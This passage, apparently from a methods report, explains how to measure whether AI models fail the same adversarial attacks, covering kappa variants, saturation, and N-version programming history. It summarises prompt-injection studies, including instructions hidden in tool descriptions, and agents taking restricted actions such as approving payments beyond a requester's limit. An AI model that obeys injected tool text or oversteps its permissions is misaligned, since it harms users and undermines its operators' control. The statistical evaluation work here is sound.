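Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested a remedy on recall, precision and F1, which are common measures of text classification. She adds a few invented observations to the data before resampling. For F1, she divides them equally among the four cells of the two-by-two table. In her simulations, this method was more accurate than the ordinary bootstrap. She did not test it on kappa, where the invented observations would pull the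 estimate towards zero. For example, 30 scenarios in the proportions of the first example give a kappa of 0.60, and adding one scenario to each cell lowers it to 0.53. The method therefore seems better suited to checking whether an interval is too narrow than to producing the main estimate.

The bootstrap has to resample related rows as whole groups, as Uchibeke did with contest sessions. Otherwise, ten rewordings of each of 30 attacks produce a margin near ±0.09, when the correct margin could be close to ±0.29. A cluster bootstrap draws groups and keeps all their rows, while a hierarchical bootstrap draws groups and then resamples rows within each one. For texts grouped by writer, Anglin found the hierarchical version more accurate when each writer had a moderate number of texts, but much too cautious when each had only a few. Many attack sets have a few large groups and many small ones,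 so it makes sense to try both methods and see whether the conclusion changes.

Evaluators often want to compare two kappas, for instance to see whether models from one developer agree more with each other than with outsiders. Computing both kappas on every resample and building an interval for the difference is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because both values come from the same scenarios and may share a model. Klein and colleagues also describe a test of whether a single kappa differs from zero, which simulates independent models with similar failure rates and counts how often they produce a kappa at least as far from zero as the observed one. A significant result makes independence an implausible explanation but does not explain why the models fail together.

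### More than two models

A panel of *M* models has *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so 14 models give 91 kappas. The full matrix of pairwise values is the most informative result. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* reports this matrix for seven language models on three labelling tasks. On tests from one database, every pair exceeded 0.9. On a smaller set of 226 tests from another database, most pairs exceeded 0.8, and the disagreements were concentrated in two of the categories. This pattern suggests that the problem lay more with those categories than with one unusual model, and an average over all pairs would have hidden it.

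Averages can hide even more than this. Suppose four models each fail in half of the scenarios. Three very different panels all have a mean kappa of 0.33:

| Panel | A–B | A–C | B–C | A–D | B–D | C–D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs alike | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two matching pairs | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| One outsider | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

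The second panel would make sense if A and B came from one developer, C and D came from another, and each developer's models shared a weakness. In the third, the evaluator would want to know what A, B and C share that D lacks. Only the first panel fits a weakness spread evenly across all four models.

For example, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses three language models as graders. Their kappas averaged 0.118, but Olmo and Qwen were the only pair with more than negligible agreement. Describing the panel as three models that barely agree would be misleading, because two of them agree more with each other than either does with the third.

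The mean also depends on which models the evaluator included. If six models in a panel of ten come from one developer, 15 of the 45 pairs compare two of that developer's models. Adding a model that fails in every scenario also lowers the mean, because all of its defined kappas are zero.

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa gives one value for the whole panel. For each scenario, it uses the share of model pairs with the same outcome. If three of four models fail, for example, three of the six pairs match, so the share is 0.50. The observed agreement is the average of these shares over all scenarios. With complete data, this equals the average of the pairwise observed agreements.

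Fleiss' kappa differs in how it corrects for chance. It pools all the models into one average failure rate *p* and sets chance agreement at *p*² + (1 − *p*)², as if every model failed at the same rate. Any difference between the models' failure rates therefore lowers kappa.

For two models that fail in 90% and 30% of scenarios, Fleiss' kappa uses the pooled failure rate of 60%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.52. With the largest possible overlap, Cohen's kappa is 0.09, but Fleiss' kappa is (0.40 − 0.52) / 0.48 = −0.25. If the same two models failed independently, Fleiss' kappa would be about −0.38. So when models have different failure rates, a Fleiss' kappa of zero does not mean independence, and the value can be negative even when failures overlap more than they would if they were independent.

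Goel and colleagues reject Fleiss' kappa for comparing models because of this pooling, though they accept it for checking the reliability of surveys. For panels, they average observed agreement over all pairs, separately average the chance agreement calculated for each pair, and then apply the kappa formula to the two averages. Applied to an outcome table, this method uses each model's own failure rate and keeps zero as the value expected from independent models. It also works when one pair's kappa is undefined, whereas a plain mean of the kappas has to leave that pair out.

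Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing cells because it uses every scenario in which at least two models have an outcome. It pools failure rates as Fleiss' kappa does, with a small correction for sample size, so the two are almost identical on a complete table of failures and non-failures. However, the missing cells may not be random. If text-only models skip all attacks that use images, different pairs of models are compared on different kinds of attack, and the single alpha value doesn't show this.

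*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that most evaluations of agents use agreement statistics badly. Of the 55 papers it surveys, 26 report no chance-corrected statistic, though Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of error, not as a random sample. He recommends Cohen's kappa only for two fixed raters who score every item, Fleiss' kappa for larger panels with complete yes-or-no data, and alpha when ratings are missing.

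This is good advice for graders, who are all supposed to measure the same thing and could in principle replace one another. It does not apply directly to the models under attack, because each column belongs to one named model and the evaluator wants to know how particular models relate. Every pair of complete columns also meets Caban's condition for Cohen's kappa, since the same two models face every scenario. For an outcome table, the matrix should come first, with a panel statistic beside it if readers need a single number.

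Resampling also gives the uncertainty for a panel, with each row holding the outcomes of all the models. *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* reports that an existing variance formula for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals and proposes a general replacement. Neither approach accounts for the choice of models, so an interval from resampled scenarios describes how these four or ten models would agree on similar attacks but doesn't extend to newly released models.

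### Using answer probabilities

Ordinary kappa uses only what each model did, so it treats a confident choice and a near tie the same way. Goel and colleagues designed chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to use the probabilities that models assign to each option in a multiple-choice question. CAPA keeps the formula for kappa but changes how observed agreement and chance agreement are computed.

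In CAPA, observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Two models that choose different wrong answers therefore count as disagreeing. Chance agreement is based on the average probability that each model gives to the correct answer, and on the assumption that independent models would spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

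Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct on the first question and wrong on the second. If each model picks its more probable option, both are right on the first question and wrong on the second, so kappa computed on right and wrong answers is 1. If one answer is instead drawn at random from each model's probabilities, the chance that the two answers match is 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, or 0.61 on average. Chance agreement is about 0.51, and CAPA is 0.21.

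Even identical models can have a low CAPA. If the first model in this example were compared with an exact copy of itself, CAPA would be only 0.49, because two draws from the same uncertain model often differ. CAPA approaches 1 only when the models are nearly certain of the same answers.

Goel and colleagues limit their experiments to multiple choice, but agents under attack rarely choose from a fixed list of answers. The idea still applies if the evaluator has run each scenario several times, because the share of failed runs estimates the probability of failure. The result is the kappa we would expect if each model ran each scenario once. Like CAPA, it can be well below 1 for two models with identical probabilities.

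### Why the usual labels have no fixed meaning

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In their example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans each sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients into four levels of certainty about multiple sclerosis. They gave the same diagnosis in 43% of the Winnipeg cases and 48% of the New Orleans cases, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

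Later authors label the same values differently. Khandelwal calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate, where Landis and Koch would say substantial. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, and adds that many texts recommend at least 0.80. Caban writes that the 1977 scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha instead, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system may be deployed.

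Those minimums are also for graders, who need high agreement because if two of them disagree about whether an attack succeeded, at least one is wrong. Two models can respond differently to an attack without any measurement error, so a low kappa between them is a finding about the models, and there is no minimum they should reach.

The labels also don't account for kappa's ceiling or its margin of error. A pair with failure rates of 90% and 30% can't score above "slight", even if every attack that breaks the stronger model also breaks the weaker one. With 30 scenarios, the interval around a kappa of 0.60 runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". Writing "kappa was 0.60 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.89) on 30 scenarios, with both models failing in half of them" gives readers much more information than "moderate agreement".

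## What happens when nearly every attack succeeds or fails

Kappa is easiest to interpret when both models fail in about half of the scenarios, but in many attack tests the failure rates are far from half. A test is saturated for a model if the model fails in nearly all scenarios or in nearly none. On a saturated test, two models can have almost identical outcomes and still get a kappa close to zero.

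In each row of the next table, two models have the same outcome in 92 of 100 scenarios. Only their failure rate changes.

| Each model's failure rate | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 0.500 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.680 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 86 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.820 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 91 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.16 |
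| 96% | 92 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.923 | −0.04 |

The drop comes from chance agreement. If two unrelated models each fail 95% of the time, then in 100 scenarios they will both fail in about 90.25 (0.95 × 0.95) and both resist in about 0.25 (0.05 × 0.05). They therefore match in about 90.5 by chance, which leaves room for at most 9.5 more matches. The pair in the table matches in 92, which is 1.5 above chance, so its kappa is 1.5 / 9.5, or 0.16. At a failure rate of 50%, chance would account for only 50 matches, and the same 92 would give a kappa of 42 / 50, or 0.84.

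If both models fail in every scenario, chance agreement reaches 1 and kappa is undefined. If only one model fails in every scenario, kappa is zero, as with Khandelwal's 15 prompts.

Kappa is undefined for a weakness that breaks every model in every scenario, so an evaluator who ranks weaknesses by kappa may put the most widespread one last. This happens because kappa calculates chance agreement from the models' failure rates, whatever caused those failures. If two models each fail 95% of the time because of a flaw in a protocol they share, the formula counts most of the flaw's effect as chance agreement and subtracts it.

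Kappa stays the same if we swap the labels "failure" and "no failure", so at 95% it depends on how many of the five attacks that A resists B also resists. If there is no overlap, kappa is −0.05, and each attack that both models resist adds 0.21. Two unrelated models that each resist five attacks would have at least one in common about 23% of the time, so the 0.16 in the table is weak evidence of a connection between the models.

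### Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradoxes

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in tables with two raters and two categories. In the first, which is the problem here, observed agreement is high but kappa is low because both raters put nearly everything in the same category. The second appeared earlier in the two pairs with 60 matches in 100 scenarios, where the pair with unequal failure rates had the higher kappa.

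Both paradoxes follow from one rearrangement of the formula. Let the prevalence index (PI) be the share of scenarios in which both models fail minus the share in which neither does. Let the bias index (BI) be the difference between the two failure rates. Then

κ = (2 × observed − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

The numerator is never larger than the denominator, so subtracting the same amount from both makes the fraction smaller, and adding the same amount makes it larger. A high PI therefore lowers kappa (the first paradox), and a high BI raises it (the second). For the pair at 95%, PI is 0.90 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.16. If A failed 99 times and B 91 times, with the same 92 matches, kappa would rise only to 0.19. When both models almost always fail, the first paradox has a much larger effect than the second.

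*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows the same pattern in three example tables with high observed agreement. Kappa is high in the balanced table, low when PI is large, and negative when the raters agree on only one of the two categories.

Whether the first paradox is a fault in kappa depends on what the raters are doing. If two doctors correctly find a disease in 95 of 100 patients, they agree because they are both right, and it seems odd to attribute that to chance. Models under attack are not detecting anything, so no correct answer would explain why their outcomes match. If both models fail nearly always, that result is important, but readers can already see it in the failure rates.

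### A published example with AI judges

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, report one of the clearest recent cases. Their raters were five AI models acting as judges, and nobody was attacking them. Each judge read 6,675 harmful prompts collected from eight sources and decided whether a prompt asked for working code or for knowledge. Fleiss' kappa over all the prompts was 0.767. In four of the collections, however, more than 99% of the prompts asked for code:

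| Collection | Prompts | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 0.850 | −0.081 |

Young and Moody also compared this panel's majority labels with those of an earlier panel of five different judges. The two panels agreed on every MalwareBench and RMCBench prompt, but Cohen's kappa was undefined because all the prompts within each collection had the same label. On another collection, the panels agreed on 96.9% of the prompts, and kappa was 0.952.

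They treat the negative values as an artefact of the formula and recommend observed agreement for these four collections. But the values carry some information. On RedCode, the judges were unanimous on 100 prompts and split four to one on the other 60, so no prompt had more than one dissenting label. If the 60 dissents had fallen at random across judges and prompts, about eight prompts would have had two or more. The negative kappa reflects this lack of overlap, whether one judge supplied most of the dissents or several judges dissented on different prompts.

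Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) interpret the same pattern in the opposite way in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had AI judges assess the same answers in six languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict every time. When Command-A judged whether answers to requests for advice were refusals, its verdicts matched 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. GPT-4o-Mini's verdicts matched 100% of the time, and alpha was undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that such high raw agreement reflects how common one label is and does not show that the judge is reliable.

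When nearly every item has the same correct label, a careful judge and a judge that always gives that label produce almost the same data. Only the items with the other label can distinguish them. On three collections that contain both kinds of prompt, Young and Moody's same five judges reached kappas from 0.66 to 0.91. This supports their view that the panel was also reliable on the one-sided collections. An attack test needs the same kind of variation, which a saturated set of scenarios doesn't provide.

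### When nearly every attack succeeds

*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads to learn what the tool does. The tools were connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside software. Eight older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, were each tested five times on each of 32 cases, all in the same scaffold. An attack counted as successful only if it left physical evidence, such as a new file or a logged transfer.

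The five most capable models failed between 89.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 99.7% (GPT-4o) of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro second highest at 98.0%. Some of the published rates, such as 99.8% for one group of attacks, are impossible with at most 160 runs per model, so they are best treated as approximate.

At these rates, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the same outcome about 98% of the time even if their failures were unrelated. The kappa for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not exceed 0.05, however closely their failures overlapped. Liu and colleagues call the vulnerability systemic, and the failure rates are good evidence that it was widespread among these models, whatever the value of kappa.

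Saturation was less severe for some kinds of attack. When the attack aimed to bypass permission checks, seven of the eight models failed at least 98% of the time. When it aimed to misuse files, five models failed between 62% and 65% of the time, and the other three at least 96%. Agreement among those five would be worth measuring, because their similar rates might mean that the same file attacks failed against all of them. As with SafetyDrift, the rates alone aren't enough to tell.

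### When almost none does

Strong models produce the opposite problem because they rarely fail. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents office requests that sometimes broke the company's rules, such as a request to approve a payment above the requester's limit. The agent should have held back in 187 cases, and each of the 12 models ran every case three times. GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol were each unsafe at least once in only two of those 187 cases.

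If we record a failure whenever any of the three runs was unsafe, there are three possible tables for this pair:

| Failures in common | Both fail | Only Astra fails | Only Sol fails | Neither fails | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 183 | 0.979 | −0.01 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 184 | 0.989 | 0.49 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 185 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Across the rows, observed agreement hardly changes, but kappa covers almost its whole range. The published totals suggest that the last row is the most likely. Each model had five unsafe runs: two in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. For both models, all five came from a group of only eight cases in which the company's records did not confirm the requester's claim. The runs also split the same way between two levels of difficulty. Still, these totals don't prove that the models failed the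 same two cases.

Even a confirmed kappa of 1 would be fragile, because there are only two failures per model. If one model also failed a third case on its own, kappa would drop to 0.80, and a single grading error could cause that. Zhao and Lin tested their grader on 284 examples written to expose its mistakes, and it missed 12 of 170 harmful examples and flagged 5 of 114 harmless ones. They warn that these are not its error rates on ordinary runs.

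Small counts can still be evidence against independence. If two models each fail 2 of 187 cases and their failures are independent, the chance that they share at least one failure is only about 2%. One shared failure would therefore suggest some connection, such as a case that is hard for any model, though the size of kappa would still be very uncertain.

Whether a test counts as saturated also depends on what a row represents. In the public prompt-injection competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, no model failed in more than 8.5% of attempts. With one row per attempt, nearly every cell would be a non-failure. If the least and most vulnerable models faced the same attempts and failed independently, their results would match on about 91% of them. However, at least one attempt succeeded in 35% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5, and in every scenario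 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. With one row per scenario, kappa is undefined between Gemini and DeepSeek, and zero between either of them and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Alternatives to kappa

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa when one outcome dominates. The next table shows their values for two pairs of models that fail 95% of the time. The first is the pair from the start of this section, which has 92 matches, and the second is a pair of unrelated models.

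| Statistic | Unrelated models | Pair with 92 matches | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0 | 0.16 | How far does agreement exceed what the failure rates predict? |
| PABAK | 0.81 | 0.84 | How often do the models match, on a scale from −1 to 1? |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | How often do they match, if only guesses can match by chance? |
| Agreement on failures | 0.95 | 0.96 | When one model fails, how often does the other fail too? |
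| Agreement on non-failures | 0.05 | 0.20 | When one model resists, how often does the other resist too? |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 5.7 | How strongly does one model's failure predict the other's? |

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is the value kappa would have if PI and BI were both zero, with each model failing half the time, but the models still matched as often as they do now. Comparing PABAK with kappa helps show how much of a low kappa comes from a lopsided table. For example, *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* compares two computer systems that issue medical reminders. For one reminder, kappa was 0.10 and PABAK was 0.85, because the systems usually agreed that no reminder was needed.

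But PABAK does not correct for the actual failure rates, so two unrelated models get 0.81. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* cautions that PABAK does not measure the same kind of agreement as kappa. *Concordance between Self-Reports and Medicare Claims among Participants in a National Study* calls PABAK uninformative on its own and recommends reporting it only alongside kappa.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a more stable coefficient for data in which kappa gives unexpected results. Gwet reasoned that raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they probably guess less when nearly all their labels are the same. AC1 therefore sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two failure rates. This is 0.50 when *q* is 50%. When both failure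 rates are 95%, it is only 0.095, while kappa uses 0.905. The rest of the formula is the same as for kappa.

Gwet's AC1 works well for raters who label cases that have a right answer. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* examined pairs of raters who diagnosed personality disorders and found that, for several diagnoses, kappa was 0 while AC1 was between 0.858 and 0.890. We would get these values from eight or ten patients if one rater never made the diagnosis and the other made it once. A kappa of 0 seems too low for raters who disagreed about only one patient. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* makes a similar case with curves for two equally accurate raters. Kappa became misleading once more than 60% of cases were positive, but AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement.

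The argument carries over poorly to models under attack. A model that fails 95% of the time isn't guessing, but its failures are evidence about another model only if both models' failures depend on the same scenarios. AC1 is 0.90 for two unrelated models and 0.91 for the pair with 92 matches. Agreement also looks high when failures are rare. If GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol failed entirely different cases, AC1 would be 0.98 and PABAK 0.96. An evaluator who switched to either statistic would find high agreement in every saturated test, whether or not the models share a pattern.

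Agreement on failures is twice the number of joint failures divided by the sum of the two models' failures. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting it alongside the same figure for non-failures. In its example, examiners agreed 94% of the time on the common finding and 22% on the rare one, a difference that would not be visible in a single overall figure.

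For attack tests, agreement on the rarer outcome is more useful. When nearly every attack succeeds, agreement on failures (successful attacks) is close to 1 for any pair of models, but agreement on non-failures shows whether they resist the same attacks. When nearly every attack is resisted, agreement on failures is more useful. For the two GPT models, it would be 0, 0.50 or 1, depending on how many failures they share. Neither figure corrects for chance. If two unrelated models fail equally often, their expected agreement on failures equals their failure rate.

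The odds ratio divides A's odds of failing in the scenarios that B fails by A's odds of failing in those that B resists. For the pair with 95% failure rates, this is (91/4) / (4/1) = 5.7. The odds ratio is 1 when the models fail independently, and any given value can occur at any failure rate. An odds ratio of 5.7 corresponds to a kappa of 0.16 when both models fail 95% of the time, but 0.41 when both fail half the time. The odds ratio is therefore the best of these statistics for comparing an association between tests with different failure rates.

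The odds ratio depends heavily on the smallest cell. The usual approximate 95% interval around 5.7 is wide, from 0.5 to 63, because only one attack failed against both models. If that cell were empty, the odds ratio would be 0, and if either model had no attacks that failed against it alone, the odds ratio would be infinite. Analysts often add 0.5 to every cell to avoid these extremes, but then the result depends partly on the added numbers.

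No summary statistic can make up for outcomes that the test didn't produce. The four counts take up hardly more space than one of these statistics, and they show how few scenarios the result depends on. For example, "both fail 91, only A 4, only B 4, neither 1" shows that failures are widespread and that there is almost no evidence about whether the two models resist the same attacks. If the evaluator also wants a statistic, the best choice would be kappa or the odds ratio, reported with its interval.

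### Changing the test so that outcomes vary

A better solution is to run weaker and stronger versions of each attack, so that every model fails some of them and resists others. In the tool-description test, attacks succeeded on average 95.2% of the time through a familiar tool and 82.8% through a newly added one. With the familiar tools, six of the eight models failed almost every time. With the new ones, failure rates ranged from 56.3% to 99.7%, and both Claude models were at 81.3%, which leaves some non-failures to compare. The tool changed as well as the attack, so the test doesn't isolate attack strength, but it shows that a weaker version can lower some models' failure rates while others still fail almost every time.

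Making attacks stronger is often harder. Zhao and Lin first tried disguising the problem in their cases. They removed labels such as "confidential", moved the deciding fact into ordinary records, hid one bad item among 10 to 20 routine ones, and deleted the rule from the text the agent could see. GPT 6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 still caught the problem in nearly every case.

Removing the evidence about whether an action was allowed had more effect. In a separate study of six models on 27 tasks, agents took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs when that evidence was missing, compared with 3.5% when the records showed that the action was forbidden. On one task, which required a running total of people whose data had gone abroad, agents took the restricted action in 26 of 36 runs, including at least one run for every model. However, four tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 such runs, so most tasks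 remained close to saturated. Without the evidence, the test also measures how models act when they can't verify permission rather than whether they ignore a clear rule, so agreement between models would reflect a different weakness.

Reusing attacks that have already worked can also raise failure rates, but a single set of attacks rarely suits every pair of models. When the competition's organisers reran their collection of successful attacks, failure rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. Nova 1 Premier failed 51% of the time, so its kappa with Qwen could now take almost any value. But the highest possible kappa for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.10 to 0.06, because Gemini's failure rate rose to 45%.

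Pooling attack versions of different strengths can inflate kappa. Suppose two models each fail 5% of 100 weak attacks, 50% of 100 medium ones and 95% of 100 strong ones. If the models' failures are unrelated at each strength, the expected kappa is 0 for each group of 100. Over all 300 attacks it is 0.54, because both models tend to resist the weak attacks and fail the strong ones. The evaluator should therefore calculate kappa separately for each strength and give most weight to the strengths at which both models fail a moderate share of attacks.

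The versions also allow a comparison that doesn't need equal failure rates. For each scenario, the evaluator can record the weakest version that breaks each model, then use a rank correlation to measure whether the scenarios that need a strong attack for one model also need one for the other. The correlation can be high even if one model always needs a stronger attack than the other, whereas the maximum possible kappa at any single strength would be low.

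Some scenarios will remain saturated at every attack strength. The evaluator should list these separately and report how many broke every model and how many broke none. Those that broke every model may include the most urgent problems in the test, even though kappa gives them little weight. But the evaluator shouldn't delete saturated scenarios before calculating kappa. In the pair that fails half the time with 92 matches, removing the 46 scenarios that both models fail would change kappa from 0.84 to −0.08. If saturated scenarios need a separate analysis, dividing the table by attack type or strength is safer because the evaluator can set those divisions before seeing any outcomes.

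## Setting the level that agreement must exceed

Evaluators usually compare kappa with zero, the value expected when two models fail independently at their own rates. But some attacks are harder to resist than others, and this alone makes models tend to fail on the same attacks. Pooling the weak, medium and strong attacks in the previous section gave a kappa of 0.54, although the models' failures were unrelated at each strength. The same happens in any set of scenarios that vary in difficulty, whether or not anyone planned the variation.

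Suppose half of the scenarios use strong attacks, which break any model with probability 0.9, and half use weak attacks, which do so with probability 0.1. Outcomes are otherwise independent. On the strong attacks, two models both fail 81% of the time and both resist 1% of the time, so they match 82% of the time. On the weak attacks, these two figures swap, so the models again match 82% of the time. Each model fails half of the scenarios overall, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. Landis and Koch would call this "substantial" agreement, but it arises only because some attacks are stronger than others.

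To get the general result, let θ be the probability that a scenario breaks a model, the same for every model, and let *p* be the average of θ over all scenarios. Two models both fail a given scenario with probability θ², so they both fail in a share of scenarios equal to the average of θ². The covariance of their outcomes is this share minus *p*², which is the variance of θ. Both models have failure rate *p*, so the covariance form of kappa becomes

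κ = Var(θ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

In the example, the variance is 0.16 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, which gives 0.64 again.

| Failure probabilities across scenarios | Failure rate | Variance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 in half, 0.6 in half | 50% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 in half, 0.7 in half | 50% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 in half, 0.9 in half | 50% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
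| 0.5 in one tenth, 0 in the rest | 5% | 0.0225 | 0.47 |

The last row resembles a test of strong models, where most attacks never work and a few sometimes do. Kappa is 0.47 even though those few attacks each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding against each model.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they studied N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Estimates of the reliability gain usually assumed that the programs fail independently.

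Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the variance result for such programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their θ is the share of programmers in a population whose programs would fail on a given input. If we draw two programs at random, the probability that both fail exceeds the product of their failure probabilities by the variance of θ across inputs. The programs therefore fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications. They also warned against treating a low θ as a sign of independence, because independence depends on how much θ varies.

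They had no data on θ, so they assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the average program fails on about one input in 5,000. A majority vote would then need 17 programs to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independent ones, but kappa would be only 0.03. When failures are this rare, kappa can be near zero even if programs fail together far more often than expected by chance.

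*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs developed by different methods and shows that this diversity makes joint failures less likely. In an outcome table, each model has its own failure probabilities, and the covariance between the two models' probabilities across scenarios replaces the variance. If model A fails with probability 0.9 in half of the scenarios and 0.1 in the other half, and model B has the opposite pattern, kappa is −0.64. So variation in difficulty raises agreement only to the extent that the same scenarios are difficult for both models.

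In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide whether radar data call for the launch of an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

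Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, about 126 cases would have had two or more failures. The actual number was 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

Agreement varied widely between pairs of programs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, they would have failed together 0.3 times on average, but the Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program did. Their kappa is 0.51, the highest possible at these failure rates. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never together with any program from Virginia.

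Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different programmers to introduce the same faults. When asked which parts had given them the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. But programs with the same fault didn't always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, yet this fault made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

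Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small application, and they said the result might not extend to others. But in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini called independence an untenable assumption and concluded that engineers have to assess the actual dependence, which is hard. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

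Debugging can also change how much programs fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. Similarly, if AI developers all train their models against the same published attacks, the attacks that still work might be the same for every model.

### Is shared difficulty the finding or a confounder?

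Researchers can disagree about whether a kappa of 0.64 shows a shared vulnerability. On one view it does, whatever caused the agreement. Knight and Leveson wrote that, from an operational viewpoint, it does not matter why programs fail on the same input. Similarly, if a company uses one model to check another and both fail on the same attacks, it has the same problem whatever the reason. If the question is whether a scenario threatens models in general, subtracting shared difficulty would remove the effect the researcher wants to measure.

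On the other view, an evaluator wants to know whether two particular models share something that other models don't, such as a base model. Difficulty is then a confounder, because it raises the agreement of every pair. If two models from one developer have a kappa of 0.64 both with each other and with other developers' models, their agreement is no evidence of a weakness specific to that developer.

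Popov and Strigini (1998) made a similar distinction in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*. They noted that the earlier models describe the average behaviour of a randomly chosen pair of programs, and they set out to predict the behaviour of a specific pair. Eckhardt and Lee were aware of the difference. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, but this doesn't refute a result about the average pair, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove that a coin is biased.

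Both views are reasonable, but adjusting for difficulty can hide a weakness that all the models share. Suppose every model in a panel treats text in a tool's description as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this will succeed against all of them, so these scenarios will count as difficult. Adjusting for difficulty will then remove the effect of the shared weakness from the measured agreement. Low agreement after the adjustment is therefore evidence against a connection specific to the pair, but the whole panel may still share a structural vulnerability.

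The evaluator also has to measure difficulty without using the two models being compared, since otherwise their own joint failures would define which scenarios are difficult. There are three practical ways to do this:

- **Compare with unrelated pairs.** Compute kappa for models from different developers on the same scenarios. These pairs should have failure rates close to those of the pair under study, because unequal rates lower the maximum kappa.
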